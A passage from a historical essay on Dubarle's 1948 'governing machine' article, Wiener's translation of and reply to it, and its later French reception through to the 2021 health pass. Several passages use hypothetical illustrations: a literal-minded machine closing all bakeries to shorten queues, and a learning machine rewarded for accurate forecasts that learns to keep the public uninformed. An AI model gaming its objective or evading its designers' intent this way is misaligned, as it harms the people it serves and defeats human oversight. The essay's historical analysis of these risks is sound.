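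Dubarle had called a planetary government the simpler case for a machine, but it would also be the more dangerous one. A baker whom one state cuts off from flour can try to move to another, and this chance improves the result he can secure on his own. He would lose that chance if there were only one state. No foreign press or radio would tell people what their government was hiding, so the informed players could more easily keep everyone else unaware. And no foreign power could join the citizens in a coalition. World government might still be worth having if it prevented a nuclear war, but Dubarle does not weigh the two dangers against each other.

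### Anthropologists and a philosopher

After the vision of hell, Dubarle ends the article mildly, writing that "it would perhaps not be a bad thing" to add the anthropologists and the philosopher. He was trained in logic and interested in the subject, so he may have been thinking of someone like himself.

Wiener thought that even strange customs often help keep a small community stable, and that explaining how was part of an anthropologist's work. Anthropologists could have told Dubarle about societies that keep order without a deceived public or a privileged leader. A philosopher could have asked who decides which decisions the machine should count as favourable.

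The New York group already had both, and had also included the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who with others represented the study of opinion sampling and "the practice of opinion making". Specialists in human behaviour could help an informed minority manage the public as easily as warn against it, so adding more of them to the team would not by itself have prevented the state that Dubarle feared.

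## How did Norbert Wiener answer, and what did his translation change?

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) agreed with Dubarle that cybernetics needed anthropologists and philosophers. The book was a popular, non-mathematical sequel to *Cybernetics*, and he revised it in 1954. In the tenth chapter he quoted the whole political part of Dubarle's article in English and then replied to it. Quotations here are from the 1954 edition.

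Wiener called Dubarle's article "a very penetrating review" and disputed rather little of it. Pontoizeau (2016), in *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle*, instead presents the exchange as a lively debate that Dubarle started with a "virulent" article.

Wiener's chapter starts with machines that help people, such as a glove that would let the deaf feel speech through their fingers. He then turns to machines with "very sinister possibilities", starting with the chess machine. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had proposed a better one than Wiener's. It would also consider which player controlled the board and look further ahead when an exchange of pieces was unfinished. Wiener accepted that it might play like a strong amateur or even a master. Shannon had also suggested that it could lead to a machine for evaluating military situations and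 choosing the best move. Wiener took this very seriously because von Neumann and Morgenstern's book had impressed people, "not least in Washington". He next introduces Dubarle's idea as the chess machine "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

Dubarle's article in *Le Monde* described the governing machine alongside more peaceful ones, including one that would search libraries and one that would run a postal-cheque office. Wiener leaves these out, along with the rest of the article's first two-thirds, so his readers saw the governing machine only as a development of a war-gaming device. Wiener had drawn no political lesson from chess in 1948, and Dubarle may have suggested one to him.

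### What changed in English

Wiener names no translator, so the English is presumably his own. Much of it closely follows the French text that Pièces et main d'œuvre transcribed, but some of it is careless, and a few slips change the argument.

One of Wiener's translation choices concerns what the machine has to know. Dubarle wrote that it would forecast from people's average psychology and from the *mesures* that can be taken at a given moment. In French, *prendre des mesures* can mean either to take steps or to take measurements. Wiener chose the second meaning and wrote of "quantities which it is possible to measure".

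Dubarle more probably meant steps the government could take. Triclot reads the passage this way, and lists the effects of policies among the things the machine's model must include. Dubarle had also just mentioned collecting information, so a reference to measurements would have added little.

In the bread shortage, the machine Dubarle probably meant would make a separate forecast for each measure. The machine in Wiener's translation would make a single forecast from the current stocks and prices. A few lines later, it is still supposed to find "the most favorable decision", but the translation doesn't indicate how the possible decisions enter the calculation.

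Wiener also mistranslated the sentence on von Neumann. Dubarle wrote that human affairs resemble von Neumann's games, *except* that their rules are incomplete, the players fairly numerous and the data varied. In Wiener's version, "these games have an incomplete set of rules", while "there are other games" with a very large number of players. "These games" now appear to be von Neumann's own, although von Neumann required complete rules, and the "other games" have no clear connection with politics. The translation loses Dubarle's admission that the theory did not quite fit human affairs.

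Wiener's translation also made Dubarle's conclusion more definite. Dubarle wrote that the machine *would* define the state as the shrewdest player and the sole supreme coordinator. Wiener wrote that machines of this kind "will define" the state as the best-informed player, and that the state "is the only supreme co-ordinator". His present tense presents one of Dubarle's assumptions as a fact. He also translated Dubarle's verb for cornering the other players as "beat".

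Two of the changes happen to improve the argument. Dubarle called the state *avisé* (shrewd), which Wiener translated as "best-informed". In matching pennies, shrewdness doesn't help the state against a citizen who tosses his coin, but a state that can see the coin always wins. Dubarle also described several *joueurs avertis* (informed players) exploiting an unaware public, and Wiener replaced them with "a skilled player". A single exploiter has no rivals, so the game is more likely to be stable.

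Wiener's translation also changes the reason for wanting a machine. Dubarle complained about the *têtes* of politics, its leaders, and about its usual institutions. Wiener's version refers instead to "the inadequacy of the brain" when it deals with the machinery of politics. This makes a stronger case for the machine, because voters can replace poor leaders but not the human brain.

The remaining differences are smaller:

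| Dubarle's French, translated closely | Wiener's English | Result |
|---|---|---|
| economic phenomena or changes in opinion | "the development of opinion" | The economy drops out here, but "production and the market" remain in the next sentence |
| a single government of the planet | "a human government of this planet" | World government disappears until the "great World State" near the end |
| deterministic thought, as in today's calculators | "probabilistic, rather than deterministic thought, such as is exhibited" in them | Computers may seem to think in probabilities already |
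| playing machines are enough to establish this | "is considered to establish this" | Dubarle's own claim becomes a general opinion |
| the rules can change very rapidly | "may even be more rapid than these" | The sentence no longer makes sense |
| a fairly good example (the Gallup poll) | "a very good example" | A weak example sounds stronger |
| lovers of the *meilleur des mondes* | "lovers of the best of worlds" | Huxley disappears |
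| any lucid soul | "every clear mind" | The friar's "soul" is gone |

The reference to Huxley is the biggest loss among these. Readers of *Le Monde* could picture the public of his novel, but "the best of worlds" would make an English reader think of Voltaire or of no author at all.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener first dismisses the fear that the machine might take control of humanity by itself, because he considers it "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a person's independent, purposeful behaviour. Dubarle had not suggested that it would take control. In his article, the machine has no wishes of its own and gives power to the state.

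Wiener saw two real dangers. A person or group might use such machines to increase their control over everybody else, or political leaders might govern by techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if someone had designed them for a machine. The second danger requires no machine. A ministry already governs this way if it sends every bakery the same amount of flour, however many people live nearby, and gives the matter no further thought once the flour is sent.

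He then explains that people had been protected so far because the machine could not "yet take into account the vast range of probability that characterizes the human situation". It could dominate only a society in "the last stages of increasing entropy", where the statistical differences between people had vanished.

Entropy is a physicist's measure of disorder. Left to itself, a closed system drifts towards sameness, as hot and cold water in the same tub both end up lukewarm. Wiener thought that living things and societies could hold out against this drift for a time, and that a society that had stopped doing so would consist of people who were all alike. (The word can confuse readers who know Shannon's theory of information. In that theory, a population in which everyone is certain to make the same choice has an entropy of zero.)

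His argument works better for individuals than for crowds. Suppose that 10,000 households decide independently whether to buy extra flour, and that each is as likely to buy as not. The expected number of buyers is 5,000, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the number strays from that figure, is

√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50.

Now suppose that half the households are nervous and buy with a probability of 0.9, while the other half are calm and buy with a probability of 0.1. The expected number is still 5,000, but the standard deviation falls to

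√(10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 30.

In general, if household i buys with probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these probabilities over n households, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

n × p(1 − p) − Σ(pᵢ − p)².

The second term grows as the households become more different, so variety makes the total easier to forecast. The forecast of a total fails badly when people react alike to the same news. If all 10,000 households act on one rumour, the number of buyers may be 0 or 10,000. This danger is closer to Dubarle's objection than to Wiener's.

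Variety among people protects them from the threat of ruin, because a state that wants to force each person to choose between ruin and cooperation must know who would really be ruined. It could not learn from average figures that the baker depends on others for flour and the farmer does not.

Wiener does not discuss Dubarle's point that the rules change during play, or Dubarle's two conditions for stability. He also does not repeat his own 1948 argument that social statistics cover too short a time, which was probably the stronger objection.

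The next chapter draws a distinction that would have helped him. Wiener writes that a physicist can trust nature not to answer each discovery with "a change of policy" designed to frustrate him. He calls this view Augustinian, after the theologian who held that evil was only an absence of good. The opposite view is Manichaean, after a religion that saw evil as an army with plans of its own. A ministry that forecasts the harvest has an Augustinian problem, because the weather does not respond to forecasts. If it also forecasts how much grain the farmers will sell, it may have a Manichaean one, because farmers may read the forecast and act to defeat it. A governing machine would have to deal with both kinds of problem and tell them apart. Wiener thought that a scientist with a detective's suspicions would waste his time foiling tricks that nobody meant to play, and a government that treated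 every citizen as an opponent would waste its effort in the same way.

### A governing machine made of people

Wiener made the surprising claim that a sort of governing machine was "now essentially in operation on both sides of the world conflict". He meant a mechanical technique used by "a machine-like group of men devoted to the formation of policy", not a computer. He wrote that government agencies were bent on applying game theory to military purposes, and that the theory was already shaping new ideas of economic conflict and propaganda.

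Wiener thought the Russians had perhaps improved on Western game theory, much of which assumed that both sides had unlimited abilities and were limited only by their cards or the position on the board. The Russians seemed to treat the players' psychological limits as part of the game, especially how easily they tire. In matching pennies, a tired opponent may stop tossing his coin and fall into a habit, and a player who waits for this can win more than the value of the game.

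Wiener says that the evidence about the Russians lay "rather in deed than in words", but he describes no deed and names no American agency. His claim is plausible, since he knew many people in military research, but he gives readers no way to test it.

It also stretches Dubarle's idea a long way. Dubarle's state was powerful because nobody else coordinated anything, whereas two hostile states, each with its own governing machine, would not have that advantage over each other. In a zero-sum game, each could secure the value of the game and no more. If these two machines were dangerous, it was instead because the theory, as Wiener describes it, assumes an opponent who always follows the best policy for victory, and planners who believe this may take a conciliatory step for a trick.

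Wiener nevertheless credits Dubarle with drawing attention to "the growing military and political mechanization of the world", but that was Wiener's own subject. Dubarle had described a machine that did not exist and that he did not expect soon, and his only military example was the anti-aircraft predictor.

Wiener placed the danger in the people who would use the machine, and he made it much clearer whom he had in mind in the 1950 edition than in the 1954 one. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian of science, compares the two in his introduction to a 1989 reprint. In the first edition, Wiener presented the whole book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" and criticised organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. In its last pages he accused American conservatives, soldiers and "great merchant princes" of copying Russian propaganda methods. He compared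 the FBI to the Soviet secret police and attacked the congressional committees that investigated people's loyalty. He also called the Catholic Church totalitarian, although he had quoted Dubarle, a Dominican, with approval a few dozen pages earlier.

The 1954 edition dropped most of the criticism of America. Its theme was the influence of the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had helped to replace strict laws with probabilities. Heims connects the change with the politics of the McCarthy years, when a publisher might well have preferred a less pointed book. He adds that Wiener was busy with other projects and gave the revision little attention, though he must have agreed to it.

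How much else changed is disputed. *cybernetics and the Internet* (Newmedia, 2006), a mailing-list post signed by Mark Stahlman, calls the editions "practically different books", but Heims found several chapters essentially unchanged. The reply to Dubarle changed at least a little, because the revised version refers to "the developments of the 1950s", which a book published in 1950 could not have mentioned. Stahlman also writes that the translations followed the 1954 edition. That cannot be true of the first French translation, which Johnson dates to 1952, so French readers first read the angrier 1950 edition.

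### The monkey's paw and the djinnee

After discussing the Cold War, Wiener turns to who decides what the machine should aim for, a question Dubarle had left open. Americans were proud of their "know-how", he says, but had too little "know-what", by which people determine "what our purposes are to be". He gives the example of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano with no particular interest in the music, only in the mechanism. Wiener feared that people like the engineer would accept a machine's decisions because it was so skilful, without asking what principles it followed.

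One of the two stories he uses to illustrate the result is W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. (Wiener gives the sum as a hundred pounds, but in the story it is two hundred.) A decision-making machine that cannot learn is "completely literal-minded" in the same way. If a ministry told such a machine to make the bread queues as short as possible and did not limit its choices, the machine might close all the bakeries. That would follow the instruction correctly, because there would be no queues left.

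The other story, from the *Arabian Nights*, is about a fisherman who opens a bottle and releases an angry djinnee. Wiener compares the djinnee to a machine that can learn. Such a machine, he writes, "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided, or in a way they could accept.

Wiener had prepared this point in his discussion of chess, where he distinguishes two ways to control a machine. A *constraint* permanently fixes part of its behaviour, whereas a *preference* only makes some behaviour more likely, and the machine can learn to override it. Unless its designers build in the rules of chess as constraints, a learning machine may change "without notice" into one that does something else entirely. Wiener also thought that playing badly chosen opponents could more or less ruin a good chess machine, as bad riders ruin a horse.

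The pollster's forecasts settled only if few enough voters followed them. Suppose a learning machine makes these forecasts and controls how widely they are published, and its designers reward it for small errors. Trial and error may lead it to publish less, because its errors shrink when fewer people hear the forecasts. This would produce Dubarle's first condition, a public too unaware to react, even though nobody had planned it.

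This is hard to reconcile with Wiener's statement that the danger "is not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". He says he is underlining a warning from Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon*. But in Wiener's own summary, Butler's machines conquer mankind by using people as their organs, which is almost the reverse of people using machines to control other people.

Under both positions, the blame belongs to the people who built the machine, chose its aim and decided to obey it. Wiener writes that a person who throws this responsibility on the machine, whether or not it can learn, will find the responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

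But they describe different dangers, which need different defences. Putting honest people in charge helps if the risk is that a faction will use the machine to control everyone else. Honest people could still close the bakeries by accident, or reward a machine for accurate forecasts and end up with an ignorant public. Wiener's claim that the danger lies in human use is therefore too narrow to cover his own examples. His reassurance that the machine was too crude to take over was also temporary, since he qualified it with "yet", and a machine that learns may become less crude.

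Wiener's remedy is to examine "the laws of its action" beforehand and make sure the machine's principles are acceptable. This suits a literal-minded machine, whose laws stay the same, although the bakery example shows how easily examiners could miss something. It is less useful for a learning machine, which may follow different rules after a year of use. Constraints would help, but the designers have to put them into words, and the machine will take those words literally. A machine forbidden to cut off anyone's flour may still learn to raise the price until the baker can't pay.

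Wiener ends the chapter by dropping the distinction between machines and their users. He writes that bureaus, armies and corporations are "machines of flesh and blood" if they use people as cogs rather than as responsible human beings. In his view, a person who serves as an element in a machine *is* an element in the machine. This makes his claim about the Cold War easier to understand, since a group of policymakers could follow its technique to a result none of them wanted. It also means that the "block of human beings" who control everybody else might itself be a machine.

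By 1961 Wiener thought that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". He returned to them in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). In the preface he says that he has kept the ideas and many of the comments of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and he thanks three friends by name for their criticism, but Dubarle is not among them. He also does not mention Dubarle in the opening discussion of game-playing machines, though that discussion bears directly on Dubarle's article.

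Dubarle had relied on von Neumann's theory to show that a machine could play politics. Wiener now pointed out that neither people nor machines play chess or draughts in von Neumann's way, by working out the best possible replies to the end of the game. If they could, the game would be trivial. The machines instead used rules of thumb, such as keeping their pieces mobile, and some improved with experience. A governing machine could work like this without a complete theory of politics, but it would need a great deal of experience. That would be hard to get, because a draughts program can play thousands of games under the same rules, while a government has far fewer bread shortages to learn from.

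Wiener also asked whether a creator can play "a significant game with his own creature". His examples were the contests between God and the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. He argued that such a contest is real only if the creator is not all-powerful and may lose. The inventor of a game-playing machine was a limited creator of this kind, and the draughts program had shown that he could lose.

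## What did Dubarle and other French readers make of the idea in the 1950s?

In September 1950 the monthly *Esprit* gave sixty pages to "thinking machines", with contributions from Dubarle, Georges Guilbaud and the physician Paul Chauchard. Albert Béguin, who had just succeeded the philosopher Emmanuel Mounier as editor, wrote the editorial, "The Age of Robots". Triclot finds that Béguin took inspiration from Dubarle's article in *Le Monde* but turned it into an attack on technocrats, the experts and officials who govern by technical knowledge.

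Béguin was the literary executor of the novelist Georges Bernanos, who had written the polemic *La France contre les robots* (France against the robots). Béguin's editorial warned of "an inhuman city", a world out of Kafka, where the only joy would be seeing that everything worked. He described technocrats as a "race" who claimed to lead societies with no law except "quantifiable efficiency" and "sovereign statistics".

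Béguin's technocrats needed only figures and the authority to act on them, whereas Dubarle's state would get its power from a machine and would pose no danger if nobody could build one. An official who closes a village bakery because it sells too few loaves, and never asks where the old people there will get their bread, fits Béguin's description. Wiener made much the same point that year about politicians who govern as if a machine had designed their methods. But Béguin's charge is vaguer than Dubarle's. Statistics do not force anybody to obey, and Dubarle had at least tried to explain how a state could corner a player who refused.

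### Dubarle's second article

Dubarle's contribution, "Idées scientifiques actuelles et domination des faits humains" (Current scientific ideas and the mastery of human affairs), was much calmer than the editorial. He wrote that a number of books and articles had led educated readers to think science was about to master the complexity of human affairs and make "an at last rational government" possible. He must have known that his article in *Le Monde* was among them. But he now wrote that the resources for such a government "have almost not begun to exist" and that "we have time ahead of us to think about it".

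According to Triclot, Dubarle left the politics of calculating machines to Béguin and concentrated on how far mathematics could describe human affairs, using cybernetics and game theory. Dubarle, Chauchard and Guilbaud, whose article was called "Cybernetic Ramblings", all thought that people had promised far too much for the new machines.

Dubarle's judgment of 1950 was reasonable, because mathematics can describe human affairs well and still be unusable for governing. The majority game, for instance, describes exactly how three players can form alliances. To use it, a minister would need to know what each party stood to gain from each alliance, and nobody could supply those figures. His judgment was especially reasonable in France, which still had no computer.

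Dubarle had postponed his warning without withdrawing it. In 1948 he had said that the machine was not for a very near tomorrow, so his estimate of the technology had hardly changed. A danger can also be real even when there is time to think about it. But he was less alarmed than before, and I think he dropped too much of the alarm. A state could use newspapers, radio and a general fear of disorder to meet his two conditions for a stable Leviathan, an unaware public and deference to a few leaders. Béguin had good reason to be less patient, because all of these means existed in 1950.

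Dubarle kept writing on the subject. His book *Humanisme scientifique et raison chrétienne* collected five lectures and articles from 1950 to 1952. In them he treated cybernetics and nuclear energy as parts of a wider human problem with science, and he looked to Christian doctrine for the solution.

### Among the mathematicians

He also joined the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, the first French learned society for cybernetics. Robert Vallée, a young engineer, founded it, and its patrons were Wiener and the physicist Louis de Broglie. Johnson dates its founding to 1949 and Triclot to 1950. Johnson counts fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. Members included Guilbaud, Couffignal and the science writers Pierre de Latil and Albert Ducrocq.

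The members had no common programme. *L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines?* (2009) describes three of them and their general theories of machines. The architect Jacques Lafitte drew his from biological evolution, Couffignal analysed machines by something like their functions, and the mathematician Jacques Riguet took an algebraic approach.

By the early 1960s Dubarle was working on operational research, the use of mathematics to help organisations make decisions, such as how many delivery lorries a bakery needs. Barbut (1989), in *Avant propos*, recalls the meetings of the French operational research society's commission on terminology, for which Dubarle wrote the entries on classical logic and Boolean algebra. In the discussions he often argued that classical logic might be enough for mathematicians' reasoning but not for that of decision-makers.

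Dubarle made the same argument in Guilbaud's seminar on political and strategic problems, which Pierre Rosenstiehl helped to run and some eminent figures from national defence attended. France was building its nuclear force, the Cuban missile crisis was in the news, and strategists talked of "flexible response" and the "balance of terror". The group's main mathematical tool was game theory. Dubarle objected that its logic, in which every statement is either true or false, could not represent how people argue and reason in conflicts where the risks are enormous.

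Barbut gives no example, but the Cuban crisis is one. "The Soviet Union will fight if we board its ships" may be neither true nor false until the Soviet leaders decide, and the Americans' decision may depend on leaving their own intentions just as open. A defender of von Neumann could reply that this requires probabilities rather than a new logic, since an American planner can put the chance of war at 10 per cent without settling whether the statement is true today. To answer that, Dubarle would have had to give an example of sound reasoning that probabilities cannot express.

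As an alternative, he wanted an algebra that could express the dialectic of the German philosopher Hegel, in which an idea develops through its own contradictions. He regarded this as the first test of any wider logic. He finished only the first part of the planned book, and it was not published until 1989.

In 1948 Dubarle had suggested that the cybernetics teams take on a philosopher, and he was now filling that role himself, in a room with people from the defence establishment. He still had doubts about the theory of games. But a better logic of decisions would also help the state he had warned against, since it would remove one of the weaknesses in its machine.

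### What he later said about scientists

Dubarle discussed the responsibility of scientists in an interview from the early 1960s, Parinaud's *Entretiens avec le R. P. Dubarle*. After the war, he had attended some of the meetings at which scientists imagined a world government in which they would take part. He said they were greatly disappointed to discover that to a politician "the scientist is only a subordinate". States paid for research and wanted something for their money, he said, and scientists had become "indispensable auxiliaries" but did "not have the power".

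In the interview, politicians keep control and experts work for them, whereas in the *Le Monde* article a machine might make up for the politicians' inadequacy. Dubarle had also changed his mind about a single government for the planet, which in 1948 he had called the apparently simpler case. He now thought it a mistake even to imagine one, because nations had their own languages, traditions and religions and would go on asserting themselves. If he was right, the "enormous world city" of his first article was no longer a serious prospect, though a national Leviathan still was.

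He thought scientists should be ready, at some point, to refuse to do certain things again, whatever the pressure. He borrowed Aristotle's image of an army in flight, in which one soldier stops, then stops another, until the line holds. Such a coalition forms one member at a time, so the first soldier to stop may be killed before anyone joins him.

At the end of the interview he raised the old fear again, this time about biology. Scientists would soon know much more about the links between mind and body, he said, and "it will be possible to act on individuals or masses". He said people had to learn to use this knowledge properly, but did not mention calculating machines.

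### Couffignal's calculating office

Triclot argues that Dubarle's article, despite its hostility, helped the French to accept the computer, because readers who imagined computers governing a state could see that the machines did more than arithmetic. Without the nightmare, he writes, the governing machine is one of the main French definitions of a computer, perhaps the main one, as a tool for the rational management of organisations. He also sees the governing machine as a magnified version of the one Louis Couffignal was trying to build in Paris.

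Couffignal's machine was to work like an office of human calculators, so he considered the arrangement of its parts above all a problem in the scientific organisation of work. Suppose processing a postal cheque takes four steps of one second each. One clerk who does every step needs 400 seconds for a hundred cheques. Four clerks who each do one step finish the first cheque after four seconds and then another every second, so they need 103 seconds. Couffignal expected this division of work to let his machine match the speed of the American machines with less delicate parts.

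The same approach was supposed to spare him a large electronic memory. The machine would record its intermediate results on a tape in the order in which it would need them again, then read them back. This works when the order is known beforehand, as it is in most routine accounts, but not when the next step depends on what the machine has just found. Triclot notes that the design had no conditional branching, the ability to choose the next instruction according to a result. Such a machine could subtract cheques from balances, but it could not by itself switch to a different procedure when an account was empty. It also could not have done the work of the chess machine, which has to follow different lines of play in different positions.

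Dividing the work among four units also makes it at most four times faster, whereas electronics had made calculation thousands of times faster. IEEE Computer Society's *Louis Couffignal* blames him for never understanding how completely this changed the problem. He still thought the task was to connect machines of the older kind. He had opportunities to learn otherwise at the large conference on calculating machines and human thought that he organised in Paris in January 1951. Wiener spoke there, and the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby showed his homeostat, a device that restored its own balance after a disturbance. *A Meeting that Missed its Mark* also lists Tom Kilburn, one of the builders of the Manchester computer.

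The National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS) had backed the project since 1947, when its board heard a proposal for a contract with the company Logabax. According to the IEEE Computer Society, nobody monitored the work regularly. While French scientists waited for the machine, Couffignal's laboratory did their calculations by pre-war methods. After the failure of 1952, the scientists turned to commercial computers, especially foreign ones. The CNRS abolished Couffignal's post in 1957.

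### Influence or a shared outlook?

Dubarle's article does resemble Couffignal's view of computing, as Triclot points out, but the dates show that Couffignal had the idea first. In 1939 he had already arranged a contract to link an accounting machine to a calculator, with a perforated tape to control both. He thought postal-cheque accounts should be among the first uses of his own machine, and Dubarle's postal-cheque machine probably came from him. This supports half of Triclot's thesis, that Dubarle's article reflects how one leading French designer saw computing, but the article cannot have given Couffignal that view.

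The other half of the claim, that the article shaped how people in France understood computers, is much harder to support. Triclot himself writes that by the time of the *Esprit* issue the governing machine was no longer the horizon of French computing, so the article would have had less than two years to have this effect.

Much of French computing then developed from other needs. At Grenoble and Toulouse, it grew out of numerical analysis for electrical engineering and aeronautics. In a mailing-list message quoted by Paul (2009), Pierre Mounier describes a French craze for cybernetics that ended in "a decided separation" in the mid-1950s, when several books on information processing excluded cybernetics from the field.

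The French word for computer, *ordinateur*, fits Triclot's picture better, since it suggests something that puts things in order. But the scholar Jacques Perret proposed it in 1955 for IBM, which had been selling office equipment for decades and wanted to distinguish its new machines from ordinary calculators. The idea of an office computer was not peculiar to France either. In Britain, the catering firm J. Lyons was using its own computer for bakery accounts by the end of 1951. That machine had a stored program, so Couffignal's interest in administration did not doom his project, but he made the mistake of copying the layout of an office as well as its work.

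To show influence, a historian would need evidence such as a letter from a post-office engineer who cited Dubarle, a ministry file that used his phrase to justify buying a machine, or a project that changed direction after December 1948. Membership of the same societies is weaker evidence, because people with similar interests join them anyway. The clearest case of influence that Triclot documents is the editorial by Béguin, an opponent of technocracy, who took his theme from Dubarle's article.

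### The communist press

French communists attacked cybernetics itself as a mystification from the United States, though they had been less hostile earlier. In April 1948, Bergier wrote in *Les Lettres françaises* that robots would soon take over from the workers, and Segal finds the article's tone not very critical. The Soviet campaign against cybernetics began in 1952 with an article calling it a "science" of obscurantists. In 1953 the Marxist review *La Pensée* published André Lentin's "Cybernetics: Real Problems and Mystification".

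Segal gives several reasons for the Marxists' hostility. The science was American, and it relied on analogies between minds and machines that looked like philosophical idealism. Wiener had also provoked them by writing that "information is information, not matter or energy" and that no materialism could survive without admitting this. A theory of self-regulating systems might also justify the free market.

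That last suspicion was unfair to Wiener, who had written that the market had no homeostasis at all. The communists would have found Dubarle's warning awkward to use in any case, because "cooperation according to the plan" described Soviet ambitions at least as well as American ones. The Soviet Union had adopted a five-year plan for automating its industry in 1946.

The campaign did not last. In November 1954 the philosopher Arnost Kolman defended cybernetics before the Soviet party's Academy of Social Sciences. He argued that the West was unlikely to pay for institutes and congresses to spread idealism when it had cheaper means of propaganda. He also mentioned that the eminent physicist Louis de Broglie had chaired a French meeting on the subject. *La Pensée* printed his speech in French in 1956, three years after Lentin's attack.

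## How has the phrase been used since?

*Le Monde* printed the phrase again on 11 October 1980, above an article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the school that trained France's senior civil servants. It was now a plural and a question, "Des machines à gouverner ?", and it referred to computers full of files on citizens. Kalfon wrote that France had 120,000 automated files and was creating another 120,000 a year, and that the average French person appeared in two hundred of them. (If the first two figures are right, the number of files was doubling within a year.)

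Kalfon's article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint together with Dubarle's, doesn't name Dubarle. Kalfon or an editor may have remembered the 1948 headline, but the phrase is easy to invent independently.

### From forecasts to files

Dubarle's machine worked with averages and needed very little information about any one person, but Kalfon was worried about the individual. He wrote that each government office records one aspect of a person and so deals with an abstraction, such as a taxpayer or a patient. If the state connected its files, it could assemble an ideal image of each citizen, and people might feel pushed to resemble it. The French parliament had already passed a law against careless connections of this kind in 1978, four years after *Le Monde* exposed Safari, a plan to link government files through a national identity number.

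Kalfon comes closest to forecasting when he discusses deduction. A computer could use a person's current identity photograph to produce the one they would have in twenty-five years. Officials could then confront people with information that those people had never given or even suspected about themselves. In the bread shortage, Dubarle's machine would estimate how many bakers were likely to run out of flour, while a system of the kind Kalfon feared would deduce that a particular baker was about to run out.

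He did not think machines would rule by themselves. He wrote that a machine can do anything except scheme, punning on *machine* and *machination*, and that people always choose the questions it answers. He mainly feared that people would trust the machine blindly because they believed it could not make mistakes. Dubarle's state could corner people even if they thought the machine was wrong, so it did not depend on such trust.

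Pièces et main d'œuvre put the two articles together in October 2021, when French people had to show a health pass in cafés and on long-distance trains. Their preface describes people scanning a code at the door, where green lets them in and red keeps them out, and concludes that "the machine governs us". It draws a line from 1948 through 1980 to 2021 and calls on readers to break it. The only full sentence it quotes from Dubarle, that "we are only at the very beginning" of what could be achieved, is about faster calculators and comes long before he mentions government.

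The pass software checked that a certificate was genuine and compared its dates with a rule that politicians had made. It did not forecast anything or choose the rule, so the pass was not a governing machine in his sense.

But the policy did resemble Dubarle's dilemma of ruin or cooperation "without outside violence", which the preface does not mention. Most adults could legally refuse the vaccine, but those who did were barred from cafés and trains, and hospital staff could lose their pay. Most people could avoid these penalties with a negative test, though from 15 October they usually had to pay for it. In game theory terms, the government had lowered the payoff a person could guarantee by refusing, and had lowered it much further for a nurse than for someone who worked at home.

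People also reacted before the rule applied to them. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer estimated in 2022 that the French pass led to about 3.8 million extra vaccine doses before it became compulsory and 4.9 million afterwards. The early doses were a reaction to an announcement, like those Dubarle expected to upset the forecasts, but here the reaction helped the government.

### An older quarrel about machines

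Marc-Antoine Pencolé's history of the governing machine helps explain the move from forecasts to files. His essay in Berns, Dilhac and colleagues' *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle à travers les dispositifs et les pouvoirs* (2023), a journal issue on AI and power, treats the machine as an old problem that has changed form. He thinks people who worry about AI in government today often repeat one of two earlier debates, one French and one American, without knowing it. He uses Dubarle's article to represent the French debate and "Automated Government", which the federal administrator John W. Macy published in the *Saturday Review* in July 1966, to represent the American one.

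In 1965 American officials had proposed a National Data Center that would have merged the records of the census, the tax authorities, social security, the labour statistics office, the central bank and about ten other bodies. Macy argued that such systems would save money and improve administration, but his article only inflamed the opposition. The law professor Arthur Miller warned in 1967 that a central computer would collect information without limit and keep all of it, so people could be tied to a youthful mistake for life even if they had changed.

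French critics of the 1930s and 1940s had instead asked what machines did to the human spirit. The novelist Georges Duhamel and Bernanos saw a struggle between humanity and the automaton. Mounier, the founder of *Esprit*, was more hopeful. He thought machines could free people from material need and leave them more time for a spiritual life. Pencolé objects that both sides treated "the human" and "the technical" as separate things with fixed natures.

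Pencolé prefers the approach of the philosopher Simone Weil and the sociologist Georges Friedmann, who studied industrial work. In Friedmann's account, people make their tools and surroundings, which in turn change how they feel and think. The problem with the modern factory was that the machines shaped the workers' bodies and habits, but the workers had no say in the machines. Pencolé applies the same test to government, asking whether citizens can influence the system that influences them.

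He also finds the American debate too narrow, because it weighed the individual's rights against the state's efficiency and left out relations between people. He cites Virginia Eubanks's 2018 study of automated welfare in the United States. As he reads her, surveillance did not really threaten the legal rights of people seeking help, but the systems taught them standards of behaviour that social workers would not necessarily have accepted.

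Friedmann's test is good, and Dubarle had come close to it. His argument about unstable forecasts concerns people acting back on the machine, and the unaware public in his first condition is in the same one-sided relation that Friedmann found in the factory. Pencolé leaves this argument out, which makes it easier to place Dubarle beside Bernanos as a defender of the human spirit against technology. Dubarle's closing reference to a "lucid soul" supports that reading, but his pages on games do not.

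Two details of his summary also need correcting. He describes the Leviathan as the "only possible condition" of the masses' statistical happiness, but Dubarle uses that phrase for the deliberate injustice on which the world city rests. He also writes that Dubarle followed Wiener's speculations about applying cybernetics to politics, although Wiener had warned in *Cybernetics* against expecting much from such applications.

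### The sentence that writers quote

Later writers most often quote the sentence in which Dubarle dreams of a machine that would make up for "the now obvious inadequacy" of political leaders and institutions. The anonymous French collective Tiqqun used it as an epigraph in *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (2001), which argues that cybernetics has replaced liberalism as the main technique of government. Triclot and Pencolé both quote it, followed by the passage on ruin or cooperation. Neither mentions the Gallup poll or the rules that change during play.

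This is because the sentence can stand alone, and it suits both people who despise politicians and people who fear the experts who might replace them. The argument about forecasts takes most of a paragraph, requires readers to have some idea of what a game is, and relies on an election few now remember.

Leaving out Dubarle's two conditions, an unaware public or deference to a few leaders, makes him seem to predict that a sufficiently powerful computer would be enough on its own.

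The missing passage would have been most useful to Tiqqun. Their essay recommends noise, slowness and fog as ways to resist a system that works by gathering information, and Dubarle had explained why such tactics might succeed, since a crowd whose reactions change quickly is hard to forecast. His two conditions also showed how a government might respond, and a movement that relied on fog would have to counter both.

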